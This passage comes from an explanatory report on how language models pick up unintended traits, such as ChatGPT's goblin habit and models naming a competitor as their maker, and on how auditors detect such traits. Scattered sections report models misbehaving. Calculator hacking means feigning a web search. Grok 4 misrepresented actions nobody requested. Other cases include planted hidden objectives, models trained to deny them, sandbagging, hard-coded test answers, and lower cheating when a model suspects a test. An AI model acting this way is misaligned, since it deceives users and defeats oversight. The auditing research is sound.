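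Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but ChatGPT also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked these mentions during training both with and without it. They were less common without the prompt at the start, but rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could strengthen the habit of mentioning goblins. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so goblins become more common in the model's rollouts. Developers then use some of these rollouts as SFT examples, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were justified.

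GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt, but less clear evidence about how GPT-5.5 acquired it. OpenAI's measurements leave other explanations open at several points:

| What OpenAI measured | What it inferred | Another possibility |
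|---|---|---|
| Goblins became more common after new releases | Training amplified the habit | Users' requests or system prompts also changed |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words in most datasets | This reward started the habit | The preference was too slight to explain the growth, since OpenAI does not give its size |
| Mentions grew in proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | The habit spread from Nerdy training to other answers | Something else in the same training raised both |
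| GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many creature words | Reusing model-written answers reinforced the habit | GPT-5.5's own RL still included the Nerdy reward |

OpenAI's explanation accounts for all four measurements with one cause, which makes it more plausible than a separate explanation for each. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would test this explanation directly, but the report does not describe such an experiment.

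OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This does not confirm that training caused the mentions, because Nerdy was the source of two thirds of them and removing it would have lowered the total whatever the cause. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out data with creature words. As a stopgap, it added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

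The report gives no results for a model trained after both repairs. Filtering alone might work less well than hoped, as it did with Olmo's phrase "your feelings are valid", but OpenAI also removed a reward that favoured the goblin words. If later models stop using those words, it will be unclear which repair was necessary.

A small experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers can train a model to mention goblins under one system prompt, test it under others, and compare it with a copy that didn't get this training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) includes a dataset for this training. To build it, Qwen3-4B answered 10,000 ordinary user prompts under a system prompt that opens like OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and requires a goblin in every answer. The dataset keeps only the answers that complied.

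### Models that give another company's name

OpenAI's goblins passed between the company's own models. When a model introduces itself as a competitor's product, people often suspect that its developer trained it on that competitor's answers.

Many models sometimes misidentify themselves, but most do so rarely. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a March 2026 survey that asked 102 models 56 questions each, in English and Chinese, without a system prompt. Slightly over a third of the models claimed to be a different model at least once (the post gives the number as both 36 and 38). DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time and Kimi K2.5 39% of the time. In another survey, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, about 60% of models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial prompts,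 found that most models that misstated their maker named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Some researchers treat these answers as signs of distillation. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used prompts that bypass a model's training about its identity, then scored Chinese models on how readily they revealed a foreign origin. Qwen-Max said it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it. Distillation can cause such answers, as it did in the base model that often called itself Claude after training on Claude's answers.

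But a model that claims to be another model was not necessarily distilled from it. Asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said on one prompt that it was ChatGPT and on another that DeepSeek had developed it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) reported that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin. Few people would conclude from these answers that Anthropic and Google had distilled those models.

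A simpler explanation is that models pick up these identities from web text. After ChatGPT became famous, the web filled with examples of an AI assistant saying that OpenAI made it, and a new model without a firm identity could adopt that one. *Who do LLMs self identify as* suggests that language matters for a similar reason, because AI-written text in Chinese is more likely to come from DeepSeek. A reader of the March survey adds that some models pretrained on text from before 2022, and given no name in SFT, claim to be Siri or Alexa. These models could hardly have been distilled from those older voice assistants.

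Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models to identify themselves without a system prompt. They could identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but not which version they were. Variengien suggests that their self-descriptions may come more from pretraining text about earlier models than from their own behaviour.

#### The case of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is a harder case, because Anthropic has accused its developer, Moonshot, of distilling Claude on a large scale. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs on 17 July 2026. Three days later it did so in none of 40, which suggests that Moonshot had changed how it served the model. Separately, Ryan Greenblatt found that most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to one phrasing of the question. When Greenblatt wrote the start of K3's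 answer, K3 also gave dated identifiers for versions of Claude. The real Claude models never give these for themselves, so K3 may have learned them from documents or logs about Claude rather than from Claude's replies.

The post then tested whether K3 had learned Claude's character as well as its name, using the system prompt "You are Claude", which might bring that character out. K3 accepted the name in only five of ten runs, and its style hardly changed. In tests that offered a reward for lying, K3 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 11% of responses with or without the prompt, compared with 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. K3 almost never lied, but neither did GPT-5.2, so this honesty is not specific to Claude.

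GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, did change when told that it was Claude. Uncensored answers rose from 17% to 85% of its responses on sensitive Chinese topics, and its use of the same kind of phrase rose from 12% to 42% of responses. But it also said "I appreciate" in 61% of responses, compared with 1% for the real Claude, so it seems to have learned an exaggerated version of Claude's style. Telling it that it was Claude also cut its rate of lying from 63–69% to 22%, but giving it other assistant identities had a similar effect.

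A model giving the wrong name for itself is weak evidence about its training and its other traits. A correct name is not much better evidence, because a developer can replace the teacher's name in the training data or delete the answers that mention it, as Olmo's developers did.

### Traits that nobody notices

Some traits are much harder for users to spot than the goblins, the flattery or the name a model gives itself. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", which appeared in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. In GPT-5.4 this happened in 35.2 per 100,000 turns, or about once in 2,800. A laboratory test with a few hundred questions could easily miss it, and a user who received the right number would have little reason to complain.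 OpenAI can measure such a rate because it has real conversations on a scale few outside researchers could match.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and found that rates often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during those periods, which may explain part of the variation. Comparing the weeks before and after a launch, as was done for the 175% figure, can therefore mix the effect of the new model with the effects of other changes. For the misbehaviours that varied most, however, the differences between models were larger, so a big jump at a launch is more likely to come from the model itself.

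Retraining a model with different answers would give developers better evidence than before-and-after comparisons. Google DeepMind did this to trace Gemini's hereditary traits, but OpenAI has not reported doing it for either goblins or flattery. Outsiders cannot do it without the training data and the weights. They also see only the cases that a company decides to publish or that employees describe to journalists, and OpenAI published both of its accounts after users had complained. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from public cases how common unintended traits are, and conspicuous traits such as the goblins are probably overrepresented.

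## Auditing a model for behaviour nobody selected for

A test can measure only behaviour that somebody has already identified, so an auditor looking for unintended traits first has to work out what to test for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it shipped the flattering GPT-4o update, so good results on its other tests did not rule sycophancy out.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) distinguishes between fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. Fixed tests help least with a trait nobody has thought of. An auditor can instead start by comparing the model with related models, then search its behaviour, activations and training data.

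### Comparing a model with its relatives

The cheapest method is to give several models the same prompts and look for differences. A distilled model has three useful relatives: its parent (the model it started from), its teacher, and a control that had the same training on answers from another source. With invented rates of flattery, the comparison might come out in any of these ways:

| Parent | Teacher | Control | Student | Likely explanation |
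|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 30% | 5% | 12% | The teacher's answers passed it on |
| 4% | 3% | 12% | 12% | The prompts or the training method caused it |
| 12% | 30% | 12% | 12% | The parent already had it |
| 4% | 3% | 4% | 12% | Chance differences between runs, or an indirect effect of the teacher's answers |

Post-training diffing and matched pairs of questions, described earlier, are refined versions of this comparison. Both start from a known trait, but the comparison can also suggest new ones. An auditor can show another model pairs of answers in random order, without saying which model wrote which, and ask it to describe how they differ. Descriptions that recur become hypotheses to test on new prompts. With a large enough sample, even comparing how often each word appears in two releases would have picked out "goblin", which OpenAI checked only because a researcher happened to notice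 it.

Rare behaviours need some magnification. Aranguri and McGrath (2025) amplified the differences between two models' scores for each possible next token. One way to do this is to sample text from

amplified score = student's score + α × (student's score − parent's score),

where α sets the strength. Suppose the parent gives a word a probability of 0.01% and the student gives it 0.1%. With α = 1, the probability rises to about 1%, and with α = 2 to about 9%. A behaviour that would take thousands of samples to see once then appears in dozens. Accidental differences grow too, so the auditor has to check any discovery in the unamplified model.

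Comparing two models can miss an unintended trait because the models also differ in thousands of harmless ways. A trait that appears only in a particular situation will also be missed if none of the prompts creates that situation.

### Automated search for odd behaviour

Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, released in October 2025, automates the search for situations that reveal unintended behaviour. An auditor model receives a seed, a short description of a situation to explore. The auditor plays the user and simulates any tools over several turns, adapting to what the target model does. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception.

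Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a comparison of recent models using 181 seeds. Two auditor models ran each seed once, which gave 362 transcripts per target model, and three judge models scored every transcript. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. More often than any other model in the comparison, it took an action that nobody had requested and then misrepresented it when questioned.

The scores are hard to interpret on their own because they depend on how many seeds give the target a chance to misbehave, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. Running the same seeds on the parent model gives the auditor a baseline.

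The choice of seeds also limits what Petri can find. Most seeds describe dangers researchers already worry about, and an audit for sabotage may miss a model's habit of praising weak essays. A few hundred conversations are also not enough to reveal a habit as rare as ChatGPT's calculator hacking. The third version of Petri connects to Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which tests one chosen behaviour thoroughly. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as independent of any AI company.

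### Comparing activations

An auditor with access to the weights can look for a trait without guessing which situation brings it out. Model diffing compares two related models to find what changed between them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, apply it to text that has nothing to do with the training. They run the parent and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and compute

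δⱼ = average of [*h*ⱼ(fine-tuned) − *h*ⱼ(parent)],

where *h*ⱼ is the activation in the middle layer at the *j*th token. They do this for the first five tokens.

The researchers interpret the resulting vectors using two methods. In Patchscope, they insert the vector into a prompt where the model has been repeating words, and record which word it produces next. In the other, they add the vector to the model's activations while it answers everyday requests. For a Qwen model trained on numbers generated by a cat-loving teacher model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's response included a "cozy cat coffee".

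To test whether such readings help an auditor, the team gave them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. The models included ones trained on false facts, harmful advice or a secret word. Another agent could only question the original and fine-tuned models.

| What the agent had | Models whose broad training purpose it identified | Models for which it also got most of the details |
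|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |
| Activation readings, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation readings and up to five questions | 91% | 30% |

The auditor does not need the immediate parent model. In a smaller test, comparing the fine-tuned chat model with its base model gave readings that were about as useful, although that difference also included all the ordinary chat training.

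The method works less well when the training data is varied. When the team mixed the training documents with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents generally failed to identify what the models had learned. Even a tenth as much unrelated text weakened the traces considerably, and ordinary chat training left few or no traces. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time. When the team removed the vector from three small models, error on the training documents rose in all three, and error on ordinary text fell in two.

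The readings for a student trained on maths solutions might therefore reflect only its maths training. An auditor could try subtracting the control's vector from the student's. Both models have learned maths, so the difference should relate to the choice of teacher, though noise could still hide a weak trait.

### Putting into words what the data teaches

Distillation leaves a dataset that an auditor can examine even before the student exists. Filters and attribution tools did poorly on Olmo's traits because they score one example at a time. Hu and colleagues worked with the whole dataset when they recovered teachers' system prompts from number sequences. Their method, SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), has three steps:

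1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go. Train them to reduce the model's error on the dataset, leaving its weights alone.
2. Ask the same model to write out its system prompt, so that it translates the vectors into words.
3. Build the text a sentence at a time. In each round, the model proposes 64 candidates, and the search keeps the four that best predict a sample of the data.

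Eighteen of 20 runs on number sequences from teachers that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls produced a prompt that named the right animal. One prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". When used as system prompts, the recovered prompts made Qwen name the animal in 88% of answers on average, compared with 4% without a prompt. None of seven other prompt-search methods named the animal in any of its 20 runs. An earlier method that also asks the model to describe trained vectors in words succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, so that step seems to matter more than the sentence-by-sentence search.

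SALVE also worked on preference data that a teacher had selected but not written. Hu and colleagues had an auditor model read each recovered prompt and guess five ways training on the data might change a model. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs led to frequent correct guesses. Prompts recovered from random preference pairs almost never did. Most of these students were unrelated to the teacher, so an auditor may be able to use the method without access to the teacher.

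The recovered text needs careful reading because it can include material unrelated to the trait. One prompt from the sycophantic data included "I will only compliment you", but then digressed into a judgement about carbohydrates. A single prompt may also capture only a dataset's strongest effect. For maths solutions, it would presumably describe a careful tutor. Running SALVE on another teacher's answers to the same prompts would show which parts of the description are specific to the first teacher. So far, Hu and colleagues have tried SALVE only on datasets built to carry a trait.

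### Blind tests of auditors

Researchers can measure how well auditing works by planting a trait in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, but access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough.

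Human teams are hard to recruit and cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. This let them run the game thousands of times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flattered everyone, some praised only researchers from Anthropic, and some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to their behaviour.

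The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Access it requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri | Chat | 30.9% |
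| Control over the format, such as writing the start of the model's answer | Prompt format | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model writing many prompts: starts of answers | Prompt format | 51.6% |
| The same, with a helper model: having the target write the user's messages | Prompt format | 53.2% |
| The same, with a helper model: plain text for the target to continue | Prompt format | 58.0% |
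| A steering vector for honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The best tools did not need access to the model's internals. For instance, when the target model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. That led the auditor to check how the model treated people from different companies. The auditor then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions trained less strongly against confessing. It rarely found the favouritism through ordinary chat, and tools that read the model's activations did not help.

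Results depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour. On models trained on documents, plain-text continuation with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time. Tools that read activations also helped on the easier of these models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. The hardest models to audit had been trained on example conversations, then given a stronger form of training that penalised confessions. Success on them averaged 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

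Useful evidence did not always lead to a correct answer. In two thirds of the attempts that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the auditor never used it. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, which misled the auditor. One tool detected features related to programming problems in a model that cheated by writing the expected test answers into its code, but the auditor asked only general questions about coding.

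Although Petri's average was lower, its transcripts helped the auditor recognise deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone. The auditor recognised a concern for animal welfare less often with the transcripts (37 attempts) than with chat alone (60). Separate audits with different tools may therefore reveal more than a single audit with the best tool.

These rates come from a small 2025 model, and a stronger auditor might make better use of the same tools. But the rates are also generous, because the auditor knew there was something to find. An auditor of a real model has to decide whether there is anything there, and even if one of ten guesses is correct, somebody has to investigate the other nine.

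### Do planted traits resemble accidental ones?

Narrow training can make planted traits easier to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose traits emerge more diffusely, and the loss of readable traces in mixed training data supports this concern. Rosser and Lee used their tools to find planted financial advice, but could not find the source of most of Olmo's traits. Activation differences and data searches will probably work less well on accidental traits than these tests suggest.

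But the models in *AuditBench* had also learned to conceal their behaviour, whereas most accidental traits are presumably not concealed. ChatGPT, for example, mentioned goblins openly. Flattery was one of the behaviours that Haiku reliably found by chatting with the models, because it appeared in their ordinary answers even though they would not admit to it. Auditors might therefore succeed more often than in *AuditBench* when an accidental trait is obvious, and less often when it is faint.

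A fairer test would use accidental traits whose causes researchers have since found. Gemini's date confusion is a good candidate, because Google DeepMind has versions of the same model with and without it. An auditor could compare the two versions without being told how they differ. It could also compare two student models trained on answers from the same teacher, to measure how often it reports a difference that does not matter.

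### How much testing is enough

Finding no examples of a behaviour does not show that it never happens. If a model shows a trait in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Samples without the trait | Highest plausible rate | Occurrences in a million conversations |
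|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The measured rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was about once in 2,800 turns. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 turns would have contained no cases about 35% of the time, and an auditor would have needed about 8,500 turns for a 95% chance of including at least one.

The formula holds only if the auditor recognises every case. If an autorater catches only 70% of them, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.7*n*), or about 1,430 per million after 3,000 apparently clean samples. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated the miss rate of a monitor for cheating by testing it on examples that people had identified, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. False positives also create work, because an autorater that wrongly flags 1% of answers will produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000,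 while a trait with a rate of 0.1% will produce about three real cases.

Choosing the right prompts can matter more than adding samples. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 asks for comments on an essay, and the model gives false praise in 20% of those. In 3,000 random conversations, the auditor would have a 55% chance of seeing no false praise. With 14 essay prompts, that chance would be only 4%. A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompts the auditor sampled, so clean results on maths questions don't show how often the model flatters people about their essays.

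#### Differences between two models

Comparing a student with its parent takes more samples than most people expect. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

answers. That is about 1,060 for a rise from 5% to 8%, and about 8,200 for a rise from 5% to 6%. The answers should come from different prompts, because ten answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other and so give less information than answers to ten prompts.

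#### False alarms

An open search tests many traits at once, so some will appear to change by chance. At the 5% level, an auditor who compares 20 traits that have not changed has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. With 200 traits, the auditor should expect about ten false alarms. Comparing word counts produces even more, because the auditor is testing tens of thousands of words.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 200 traits, the threshold for each comparison is 0.025%, which requires about 2.6 times as many samples. It is usually more efficient to search on one set of prompts, write down a short list of hypotheses, and test only those on fresh prompts. The auditor then has to correct only for the number of hypotheses on the list.

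None of this accounts for the chance differences between training runs described earlier. To attribute a trait to a particular teacher model or reward, the auditor needs to compare several runs that used it with several that didn't.

### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering this possibility doesn't mean the model believed it, and even belief wouldn't show that it acted differently as a result.

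Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to check whether this awareness influenced a substantive choice. It did in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

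Telling a model that it is being tested changes some models' behaviour more than others'. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but the possible error in an audit is large. If a model cheats 34% of the time in real work and 7% of the time in tests it recognises, and it recognises 96% of tests, an audit will measure a cheating rate of about 8%.

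A model's suspicions about a test can also make it look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen compare how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it a purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether that purpose was correct.

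The two experiments may agree more than they seem to. The line that peralice added mentioned a benchmark that measured agent behaviour, which hints at the test's purpose. If models respond mainly to cues about what a test measures, the distortion should be greatest for traits that look like likely test subjects, such as cheating or deception. Unprompted mentions of goblins in gardening answers should be much less affected, since nothing suggests that the test measures them. Flattery could decrease or increase, depending on whether the test appears to reward honesty or kindness.

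More realistic tests help somewhat. In Petri's second version, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor model for revision. Together, these changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But some models took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because they overlooked opportunities that were now less obvious. A lower rate of misbehaviour in a more realistic test may therefore mean only that the model did not notice the opportunity. Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which can run tests with the system prompt and surrounding software the model has in real use.

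Counting remarks about tests in a model's written reasoning is an incomplete check. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness of being tested, and argues that this weakens behavioural evidence. An auditor can add evidence that does not depend on how the model acts in a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely, based partly on test results but also on Anthropic's experience of earlier models and an analysis of the training that produced the current ones. The arguments from experience and training require records of where a model came from.

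### A worked audit of a distilled model

In the invented maths case, the team has a student model trained on 50,000 worked solutions and does not yet know that the model flatters users. An audit begins with the model's lineage.

| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact starting checkpoint, and the same records for that model | Compare behaviour and activations with the parent, and check whether the teacher started from the same weights |
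| The teacher's version, system prompt and sampling settings | Test the teacher under the conditions in which it wrote the data |
| Every prompt and answer, who wrote it, and what the filters removed | Verbalise the data, replace answers, and see what the filters favoured |
| Any model that scored or selected examples | Look for traits that came from the selection |
| Training settings, random seeds, chat format and system prompt | Train comparable controls and test under the same prompt |
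| All saved checkpoints and the scores behind each choice | Find out when a trait appeared and whether selection favoured it |

If the student had also gone through RL, the auditor would need the rewards, the graders and a sample of rollouts. For a merged model, the auditor would need the parent models and their mixing weights.

Before training, the team uses SALVE to describe the 50,000 solutions and another teacher's solutions to the same problems. It looks for traits that appear only in the first description, such as an eagerness to please. It then trains the student three times with different seeds, and trains three control students on the other teacher's solutions. If the budget allows, it adds a control like CTGT's, trained on the parent's own corrected solutions.

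Next, the team assembles 3,000 varied prompts that resemble what its users will ask. Only some concern maths, because the trait may appear elsewhere. The team runs the full set on the parent, teacher, students and controls with the product's system prompt, then repeats a portion with an empty system prompt. A separate model compares unlabelled pairs of answers and describes the differences. The team also compares word frequencies, and it samples from the amplified difference between student and parent.

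An automated auditor then runs the same seeds on the student and the parent. Besides the standard seeds, the team writes some for its own product, such as one in which a pupil shows the model a weak essay or insists on a wrong answer. The team also runs a second search, in which a helper model writes the beginnings of answers and plain text for the student to continue, since these were the best tools in *AuditBench*. Finally, the team subtracts the controls' activation differences from the student's and reads what remains.

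Suppose this produces twelve hypotheses, and one is that the model falsely praises essays. The team writes fresh prompts for each hypothesis and fixes the scoring rules before seeing any answers. With twelve tests, each has to reach a significance level of about 0.4%. Detecting a rise in false praise from 5% to 8% then takes about 1,850 answers per model. People also label a sample of the answers so the team can measure how often its autorater misses the trait or reports it where it is absent.

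If all three students flatter more than the parent and the controls do not, the teacher's solutions are the likely cause. The earlier experiments suggest that replacing answers is a more promising repair than deleting them, but a maths dataset has no answers to essay prompts for the team to replace. The team could add essay prompts, with honest comments from a model that does not flatter, and train again. The repaired model needs to be tested on new prompts, because the earlier ones influenced the repair.

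To check for test awareness, the team repeats part of the audit with real requests from consenting users and compares the results with those from invented prompts. It also tells the model in some runs that the test measures honesty, and in others that it measures friendliness. If the rate of false praise changes a lot, the team should give more weight to the real requests.

An outside auditor could do little of this without the company's help. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one arrangement, agreed in November 2026. Staff from the research organisation will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal tests capture traits such as deception and reward hacking.

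The audit should report rates and upper limits, along with the prompts used to measure each one. For example, the team might report that false praise occurs in 5% of essay comments after the repair, down from 8%, and that it found no invented sources in 3,000 varied conversations, which still allows for a rate as high as 1 in 1,000. After release, the team can lower that limit by sampling real conversations. It should also keep the parent model available and run both models on the same requests, so that a change in what users ask isn't mistaken for a change in the model.
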